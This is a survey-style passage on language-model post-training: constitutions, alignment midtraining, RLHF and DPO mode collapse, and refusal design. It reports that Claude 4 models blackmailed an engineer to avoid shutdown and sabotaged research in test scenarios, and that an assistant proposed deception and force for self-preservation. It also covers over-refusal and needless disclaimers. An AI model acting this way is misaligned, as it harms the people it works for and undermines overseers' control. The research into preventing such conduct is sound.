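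Written principles are easier to revise than human judgements. When Bai and colleagues decided that evasiveness was a fault, they could edit a few sentences and generate new labels. Correcting the human data would have meant hiring people to judge the answers again.

### One general principle

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, tests how much the wording of the list of principles matters. The researchers were concerned about outputs subtler than toxic answers. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, an assistant trained with RLHF for helpfulness proposed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. Kundu and colleagues stress that such text doesn't show that the model wants anything, but they wanted to discourage it because people may give later systems more autonomy and use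 models like this one to supervise them.

Kundu and colleagues chose five traits a model might show: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on having its own identity. For each trait, they generated questions, collected pairs of answers and had a feedback model compare them using one of four specific principles. The answers came from a helpful assistant partway through its RLHF training, because a fully trained one gave less diverse answers and a pair was less likely to contain two really different responses. This matters for AI feedback generally, since a model can learn very little from a principle if both answers do much the same thing.

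"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" also tested replacing the specific principles with general guidance that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". The resulting reward model was slightly worse at spotting the five traits than one trained specifically on them, but better at detecting ordinary harmful content than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged an assistant trained with this reward model to be almost as helpful and harmless as one from the usual Constitutional AI procedure, and it expressed less desire for power. Only the largest models generalised this well from such a short instruction.

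Specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms. The general principle, "best for humanity", also moves many decisions from the developers to the feedback model. It does not specify whether a story may end in despair or whether a joke about a politician is acceptable, so the feedback model has to decide such cases using associations from its own training. Kundu and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because important moral questions then depend on an opaque AI model. A short constitution is easy to read, but it can suppress kinds of answers that its writers never considered.

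### Claude's constitution in 2026

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 goes in nearly the opposite direction. It is long, and Askell and colleagues wrote it with Claude as the main reader. They generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, and they try to explain the rules they keep. They accept that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, make violations easier to notice, and are more reliable when someone tries to manipulate the model, so they keep a small set of absolute prohibitions, for example on serious help with biological weapons.

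One argument for explaining the rules is that training on a narrow behaviour can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Askell and colleagues imagine teaching Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that does not serve the user. Claude might learn only the rule, or it might also learn that it is the sort of entity that protects itself before it helps anyone. That broader lesson could affect its answers on unrelated subjects, so a rule about one type of output could suppress others.

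The constitution also treats excessive caution as a failure. Askell and colleagues list thirteen habits they want Claude to avoid, including refusing a reasonable request over an unlikely harm, adding needless disclaimers, lecturing people who did not ask for moral guidance, and refusing to engage with obvious fiction. Two of the sixteen comparison principles from 2022 also warned against preachy or condemnatory answers, but most of the sixteen concerned harm.

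Bai and colleagues wanted their model always to explain why it refused, whereas the 2026 constitution lets Claude withhold its reasons as long as it is open about declining. Claude should not quietly write a worse answer and present it as its best effort. Users would find this kind of suppression hard to detect, since someone who gets a deliberately tame horror story may conclude that the model cannot write a frightening one.

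Anthropic narrows some of Claude's answers deliberately. By default, it wants Claude to discuss the arguments about abortion and other contested political topics without giving a personal opinion. Claude is therefore following the constitution when it declines to take sides on abortion, but probably not when it refuses to write a murder mystery. Readers can make that distinction because Anthropic has published its intentions, but those intentions are not evidence of how the model behaves. Anthropic cautions that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document, and tests of over-refusal are needed to measure how often they fall short.

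### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on whether explaining the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing the behaviour alone. The work aimed to fix a problem with the Claude 4 models, which sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios where they could read emails and use other tools, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the harmlessness training data, almost all of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from pre-training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

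The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it took the harmful action in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Average rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model did not take the harmful action | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discussed the ethics more fully | About 3% |
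| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The 15% result is surprising because every example showed the model behaving well in a situation much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues lowered the figure to 3% by instructing the model, when generating the answers, to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The model made the same acceptable choice in both sets of examples, but in the second set it more often explained the choice in terms of its values.

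The advice examples were much less like the test. In them, a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to get round oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude talked it through without acting. Training on these examples worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, but used about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. It also produced the best overall results on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

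Most of the benefit depended on the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section more closely. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The step closely resembles the 2022 revisions, but uses a passage of explanation instead of a one-sentence principle.

It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. The added instructions and the rewriting may also have made the answers more careful, more explicit about values or better written, and the experiments don't separate these effects. Kutasov and colleagues did check whether the amount of data mattered. They got similar results when they cut the sets to 8,000 examples each and repeated some of the measurements.

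### Documents and stories about the constitution

A second group of experiments changed what the model learned before it was trained to chat. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then on ordinary chat examples. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

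Many of the stories, none of which were about blackmail, described ordinary but difficult conversations in which an AI character set boundaries, handled criticism or stayed calm, with narration explaining what it was thinking. Kutasov and colleagues believe the emphasis on psychological health helped, but they allow that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. Documents taught the contents of the constitution better than chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that a base model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat may teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself.

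All these tests measure harmful actions, not the variety of the model's writing. A model that never blackmails anyone could still tell the same story repeatedly. Training on thousands of stories about admirable AIs might also make the AI characters in Claude's own fiction more alike. Kutasov and colleagues did not look for this effect, and it would be easy to miss in a safety test.

### Whether the lessons last

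Training on documents of this kind between pre-training and post-training is often called alignment midtraining. One version, Model Spec Midtraining, uses documents about a developer's written specification for its model, in the hope that the model will learn the intended lesson from later training examples. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but other groups have had more mixed results.

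OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In most of the chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same, and in the tests with tools, average scores did not differ significantly between the three. The documents were fictional scenarios, not explanations of a constitution, so the study does not directly test Anthropic's method.

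In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a closer analogue around an invented set of rules called the "Charter". An AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Under the Charter, it must ignore price and choose among qualified crews mainly by which has had the fewest runs that year. The rival policy is to hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about the Charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies pick the same crew, so the examples couldn't teach it which policy to follow. In later tests where the policies pick different crews, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time because of the text it had been trained on.

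Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher violated the Charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time. Its answers in conversation hardly changed; it could still recite the Charter, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit. A model's ability to explain its constitution is therefore poor evidence that the model follows it.

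The documents were also only partly effective at teaching rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the examples illustrated five of the Charter's seven clauses. Compliance with the other two was 53% in the model trained on the documents and 19% in a control model that was not. In a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

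Differences in later training may explain some of the disagreement with Anthropic's results. Kutasov and colleagues tested persistence using reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which rewards much the same behaviour the documents describe. OpenAI's later training covered a different subject, and the 164 examples directly contradicted the Charter. A real training pipeline could contain similar contradictions without anyone noticing. For instance, a constitution may call for honesty about uncertainty while a reward model scores confident answers higher. Baines and colleagues caution that they ran most conditions only once, mainly in one simple setting, and that AI companies may have better methods than the publicly known ones.

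### Habits learned from the examples

AI-written examples can also teach behavior that none of the principles call for. In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind described training Gemini 3 Flash on a document of desirable traits, using both midtraining documents and chat examples. To illustrate one trait, appropriate agency, the team used examples of the model asking for clarification of a vague request. Although each example was reasonable on its own, together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

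The researchers explain this as a shortcut. If a large share of the examples pair a situation with the right response, a model can do well in training by giving that response in every situation. Longer documents that also explained when not to apply a trait seemed to work better, although the team did not test this separately. If the researchers are right, this is a practical reason for a constitution to explain exceptions and trade-offs.

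To find such patterns before training, the team had a language model read batches of examples, list recurring features and count how common each one was. Opening by validating the user's emotions and opening with a direct verdict on what the user had said each appeared in more than a fifth of the data. When the team removed the examples that began with emotional validation and retrained, the rate of such openings in the model's answers fell from 26% to 20%. Doing the same for direct verdicts cut their rate from 52% to 41%.

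The filtered and unfiltered models did about equally well on the test for going along with a user's delusions, although the team had suspected that validating openings made this behavior more likely. All of them did much better than a model with no trait examples. The examples had improved the model's safety and changed how it began its answers, but the safety score measured only the first effect.

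## How optimisation turns small score differences into large ones

How often a policy writes each kind of answer depends on the reward model's scores, how hard training pushes towards high scores, and how probable each answer was before training. For the usual RLHF objective, a short formula combines all three and gives the exact probabilities that training aims for. Under common settings, the model ends up almost always writing the kind of answer that raters only mildly preferred.

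### The policy that training aims at

For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = (average score of answers drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), over all answers y

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy turns out to be

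π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) has a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). If we put this in place of the score in J(π), the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

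The first term is the same for every policy. The second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Score | Starting probability | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.000003 |

At β = 1, the three weights are 0.5 × e^1.0 ≈ 1.36, 0.3 × e^1.2 ≈ 1.00 and 0.2 × e^0 = 0.20. Dividing each by their total gives the probabilities in the table. At β = 0.1, the exponents are ten times larger, so B's 0.2-point higher score is enough to make it more likely than A, and C's probability falls to almost zero.

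For any two answers, Z(x) cancels:

π\*(B | x) / π\*(A | x) = π₀(B | x) / π₀(A | x) × exp((r(x, B) − r(x, A))/β)

B therefore overtakes A when β falls below about 0.39. At that point, its higher score makes up for starting with 0.6 times A's probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, tested a similar prediction in a small simulation with two high-scoring answers. The formula predicted that the more likely answer would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and in the trained policy it did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

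A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on the target as halving β. The examples below use the Bradley-Terry scale.

The same arithmetic applies to whole types of output. The Skywork raters' choices imply a bonus of about 0.64 for lists, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a list by about 600. If a fifth of the starting model's answers were lists, and lists otherwise scored the same as other answers, more than 99% of the target policy's answers would be lists.

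### Why DPO has the same target

DPO can do without a separate reward model because every policy is the optimum for some reward, as the paper that introduced the method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), points out. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. The rearranged formula above expresses the score in terms of the best policy. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, so β ln Z(x) drops out, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B becomes

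σ(β ln(π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)) − β ln(π(B | x)/π₀(B | x)))

DPO adjusts π to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this expression. With unlimited data, a fully flexible model and perfect optimisation, it would reach the same π\* as RLHF, so conclusions about the shape of that target apply to both methods.

In practice, RLHF and DPO can produce different models. RLHF scores answers that the policy writes during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which don't directly determine the probability of an answer unlike any of them. The original DPO paper left open how well DPO generalises beyond its data compared with an explicit reward model.

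### From a majority to near-unanimity

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability and a share p of raters prefers the first. A reward model that fits the raters perfectly gives it a lead of ln(p/(1 − p)). Dividing by β and taking the exponential gives the odds in the target policy:

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If 60% of raters prefer one of two responses that were equally likely before training, optimisation with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 raises the odds of the preferred response to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model chooses it over the other about 98% of the time.

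| Share of raters preferring the first answer | Its target share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general version in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, where the target is proportional to π₀ × p^(1/β). They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares, p, to a power between 10 and 100.

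The result extends to more than two answers if p is the share of people who like each answer best. In one of the paper's examples, 55% of people think the best way to reduce income inequality is a higher minimum wage, 20% favour education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the target policy would recommend a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

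The theorem assumes that a single set of scores can describe the raters' choices, that the reward model has learned those scores exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. The first assumption fails if, for example, most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Whether amplification does harm depends on why the raters disagree. If 80% of them answer a factual question correctly and 20% make a mistake, a model that copied the split would be wrong a fifth of the time. Amplification helps here because it works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues concede this, citing a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the HH-RLHF data, much of it thought to be noise. But the formula does not distinguish between a careless click, the view of a political minority and a mild preference for one synonym over another. Raters who barely care whether a story says "big" or "large" still pick one slightly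 more often, and at a small enough β the other word nearly vanishes.

Their DPO experiments are consistent with this. They trained a Mistral chat model on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. It often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. They also ran DPO on another Mistral model after SFT, and its probabilities on multiple-choice questions became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Neither experiment measured minority opinions directly. The stories came from a model that had already been fine-tuned for chat, so some of the repetition may predate the DPO training.

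### When the starting model outvotes the raters

Setting β to 1 would prevent the amplification in the table, but the target's odds between two answers would still be the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's odds. The target would therefore match the raters only if the starting model gave both answers equal probability. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case and assumes a perfect reward model, so errors in the scores cannot explain the mismatch.

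Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but the starting model writes B 99 times as often. The target odds for A are 1.5 × 1/99, so A gets about 1.5% of the output although most raters preferred it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version, in which one side's preference practically disappears, "preference collapse". Either the majority's or the minority's preference can disappear, depending on which answer the starting model rarely writes.

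A smaller β weakens the starting model's influence but amplifies the majority's preference. In this example, a β of about 0.08 would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split. Other pairs of answers would need different values, so no single β can match the raters on every prompt.

Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from starting models, versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the answers' probabilities. In most pairs, one answer had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect the answers' length is partly responsible, because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one.

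The experiment is hard to interpret as evidence about opinions because it measured the probabilities of individual answers. Any particular long answer is very unlikely, partly because the same point can be worded in a vast number of ways. A model could therefore express two views equally often even if a particular answer expressing one were a billion times more likely than a particular answer expressing the other. The theorem itself applies to views as well as to individual answers.

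Both papers also treat matching the split among raters as an ideal for a model's answers. This is appealing for questions about drinks or politics, but few users asking "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" would want an answer drawn at random in proportion to public opinion.

### Whether the KL penalty causes collapse

Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. both trace the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would make the target policy even less diverse. With no penalty (β = 0), the optimal policy puts all of the probability on the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. If 51% of raters preferred one of two answers, the target policy would never give the other.

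Korbak (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, therefore credits the penalty with avoiding collapse. On this view, π₀ is a prior belief about good answers and the scores are evidence that updates it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a similar case by splitting the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y | x) ln π₀(y | x)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when probability is spread over more answers. The other part rewards answers that are likely under the starting model. The paper concludes that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce, so it cannot collapse onto a few of them.

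Strictly speaking, that is true of answer C in the worked example, but C's share at β = 0.1 is three in a million, so a user would have to ask about 300,000 times to expect to see it once. These positions therefore conflict little. The penalty preserves variety, but at commonly used values of β it is often too weak to preserve much. Slocum and colleagues' more specific complaint is that one number, β, sets both the reward for variety and how strongly the model is kept close to the starting model. An altered objective could control the two separately.

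GX-Chen and colleagues find two common situations in which even perfect training wouldn't produce diverse answers. In the first, good answers have slightly different scores and β is small. With β at 0.001, which they give as a commonly used value, a score lead of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10^43 times as probable as one that was equally likely before training.

In the second, the good answers have identical scores, as they usually do in RLVR, where any correct solution earns 1 and any other earns 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all of them, so their probabilities relative to each other stay as they were in the starting model. Lowering β removes wrong answers, but if one correct proof of a theorem began 1,000 times as probable as another, it stays 1,000 times as probable at every β.

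Under the paper's definition, a solution is diverse only if every high-scoring answer has a high probability, so a policy could keep all of the starting model's variety among good answers and still not qualify. The paper's second case is therefore weaker evidence than the first that training destroys variety. It shows that the objective will not create variety the starting model lacked.

Another common explanation is that the penalty above is a "reverse" KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual intuition that minimising reverse KL lets a model settle on one cluster of good answers and ignore the rest. Swapping the two distributions gives the "forward" KL, which is supposed to make the model cover every cluster. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that RLVR researchers have paid too little attention to other divergences.

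GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so it either covers one peak or stretches across both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so minimising either direction of the KL divergence leads to the same distribution if the optimisation succeeds. Using forward KL as the penalty changes the target, but the new target can also be narrow, and it still keeps the starting model's ratio between answers with equal scores. Xiao and colleagues also find that other divergences don't remove the starting model's influence. These results concern the ideal solution, so the choice of divergence could still affect how quickly a real training run loses variety.

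### Typicality bias

According to the formula, training should not change the relative probabilities of equally good stories. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues argue that human raters usually break such ties by favouring typical text, which is familiar and predictable. They draw on psychological research showing that people like things they have encountered before and tend to judge easily read statements as truer.

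Typicality is measured here by the log-probability that a base model gives an answer. One test used HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, to check whether the more typical answer received the higher helpfulness rating.

The more typical answer won more often than not. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of winning were 1.42 to 1 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 1.47 to 1 with GLM 4.5, a chance of about 59%. An answer's predicted chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when it went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical.

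A second test used five base models and four preference datasets. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4, not people, labelled one dataset and the test did not control for quality. Even the matched HelpSteer pairs could differ in clarity or completeness. If base models assign higher probability to clear writing, some of the apparent preference for typical text is a preference for good writing.

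To see what the bias does to the target, suppose the score is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π₀(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum adds a factor of exp(α ln π₀/β), which equals π₀^(α/β). Multiplying by the π₀ already there gives

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If three equally good stories have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α/β is 4, the exponent is 5. The fifth powers of the probabilities are 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, which rescale to about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Without the bias, the starting probabilities would not have changed. The second and third stories lose most of their probability only because they are less usual.

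The example's exponent is invented, and the published estimates do not supply a realistic one. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with the two base models, but they fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β = 0.1, the lower estimate would give an exponent of 6.7 if used directly. For answers of 200 tokens, the matching α is 200 times smaller, which gives an exponent of only about 1.03. Small exponents can still matter, because long answers differ so much in probability. The derivation also uses one model both to measure typicality and to start training, whereas RLHF usually starts from an SFT model whose probabilities differ from those of the base model.

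Using the measured odds avoids the problem with units. If raters favour an answer by 1.42 to 1 because it is more typical, then at β = 0.1 its odds over a rival that was equally likely before optimisation become 1.42^10, or about 33 to 1. By this estimate, typicality bias is a serious cause of narrowing, but the figure also assumes that training reaches the ideal optimum and that typicality explains the whole preference.

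### What real training does instead

Actual training runs take a limited number of steps, learn from small samples of answers and usually stop before reaching the optimum, so the model can lose either more or less variety than the formula predicts.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters to output either 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1.0 to either number if it was correctly formatted. According to the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same. But across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

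A likely reason is that training rewards an answer only when the policy produces it, so common answers get more reinforcement. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a simplified learner that maximises the average score with no KL penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and aᵢ is its score minus the current average, then

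rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers take up the remaining 0.4. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the average score is 0.6, and both correct answers are 0.4 above it. Multiplying each correct answer's probability by that 0.4 gives 0.16 and 0.08. The difference of 0.08 favours the more common answer, which pulls further ahead even though the two scores are equal. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop that leads inevitably to collapse. With tied scores, however, the loop slows down as training succeeds, because once nearly all answers are correct, no answer scores far above the average. A training run of ordinary length could therefore end with both answers still in use.

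A KL penalty also counteracts the feedback loop. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker, shows that the share of bad answers goes to 0 or 1 without the penalty, but any positive penalty weight β creates a stable point in between. Many developers still leave the penalty out for tasks with checkable answers, as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes, and keep it mainly for tasks where a model could exploit an imperfect reward. When β = 0 and a task has several correct answers, every mixture of them earns the same average score, so the objective favours no particular mixture. The feedback loop and chance then determine how much variety survives.

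Sampling adds to the problem for rare answers. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.1% and the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, the correct one has only a 1.6% chance of appearing and being rewarded. Meanwhile, every update that strengthens the common answers lowers its probability.

Stopping training early has the opposite effect. Training starts at π₀ and moves gradually towards the target, so a run heading for 98/2 may stop at 80/20. Xiao and colleagues point out that this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the target itself is biased.

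Some training runs barely narrow the range of a model's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on open-ended requests, using a reward model trained on preference data. The average number of functionally different answers per prompt was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. Both differences are well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety in wording rose. The model had already been through post-training, which may have removed much of its variety.

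*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even spread over several options, tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the odds in its favour exceeded a million to one. Such odds would be expected from a target with a small β, although the paper attributes the failure to instruction-focused post-training in general. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that for some combinations of model and dataset, the models' answers were more varied than the data they were supposed to match.

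## Setting what the model should refuse

Refusals are the clearest case of developers intentionally suppressing what a model writes. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for working instructions for a nerve agent, can also make it more likely to refuse harmless requests that look similar. Developers therefore try to reduce two errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but reducing one often increases the other.

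### Four answers to a risky request

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. The model can decline in one sentence. It can decline, explain why and offer something else, such as advice on protecting a car. It can help in part, with an overview of well-known methods but no instructions. Or it can answer in full.

Flat refusals are the simplest to train. The developer labels each training request as acceptable or not, writes short refusals as SFT examples for the unacceptable ones, and then rewards the model for refusing or complying as labelled. Training on comparisons in which human raters judge only which answer is less harmful can have a similar effect, as it did with Anthropic's early, evasive assistant. For explained refusals, the grader has to score a refusal with reasons above a bare one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses SFT and RLHF to train explained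 refusals, partly because models trained on bare refusals often learn only the surface behaviour. For partial help, the grader has to judge how much dangerous detail the answer contains, because a label on the request is not enough.

OpenAI developed a reward of this last kind for GPT-5 and called the approach "safe-completions". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two questions to o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained on refusals. Both asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but o3 answered one in full and refused the other, because it had learned to judge the apparent intent of a request more than the danger of its own answer.

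Safe-completion training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A reasoning model receives a request and OpenAI's written policy for that category of risk, then chooses among a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

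Reinforcement learning follows, with two scores for each answer. The safety score s runs from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can earn it by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something useful. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

The table applies this to the car-theft question, with invented scores, and compares it with a simple reward for following a label.

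| Answer | h | s | h × s | Reward if the label is "harmful" | Reward if the label is "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with reasons and advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Overview of well-known methods | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With labels, the reward depends entirely on how someone classified the request. One label gives full reward to step-by-step instructions, and the other gives no reward to a useful overview. The product ranks the overview highest in either case. At β = 0.1, the overview's lead of 0.3 over the explained refusal would multiply its odds relative to that refusal by about 20 in the target policy.

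Because the rewards are multiplied, a completely unhelpful refusal earns zero, the same as a dangerous answer, so a full answer that breaks the policy only slightly could score higher than the refusal. The method relies on the model finding a better option than either, which is presumably why a well-explained refusal counts as helpful. The request still matters, because both reward models read it and OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal when a user announces a plan to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

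### How OpenAI tested the change

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one of them with safe-completion training. They sampled four answers from each model to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had an AI grader mark the answers. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The two models were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests.

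Among the safe answers, helpfulness, rated from 1 to 4, rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests and by more than a full point on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale itself. A flat refusal scores 1 by definition, safety advice scores 2, and concrete alternatives can score 3, so a model gains points just by including in its refusals the advice or alternatives that its training rewarded.

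The human evaluation is more convincing. Yuan and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that they considered clearly unsafe.

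The safe-completion model's remaining failures also tended to be milder. It did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious requests in the illicit category, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that the extra failures were of low severity. In a separate test of 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 and o3 differed much more. The grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of the unsafe answers that GPT-5's reasoning version gave to these prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the matched pair is better evidence about the method.

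### Counting both errors

Suppose a model receives a million requests, 0.1% of them harmful, and refuses 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It would make 990 correct refusals and 9,990 mistaken ones, so about 91% of its refusals would be mistakes.

Catching the last ten harmful requests would hardly change the share of refusals that are mistaken, which is 91%. Refusing only 0.1% of harmless requests would lower it to about 50%. On a test set with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the original model would make 495 correct refusals and five mistaken ones, so only 1% of its refusals would be mistaken. The model's error rates are the same in both settings, and only the share of harmful requests differs. The 91% doesn't prove that the model is too cautious, because one answer that helps someone build a weapon could do more damage than thousands of needless refusals.

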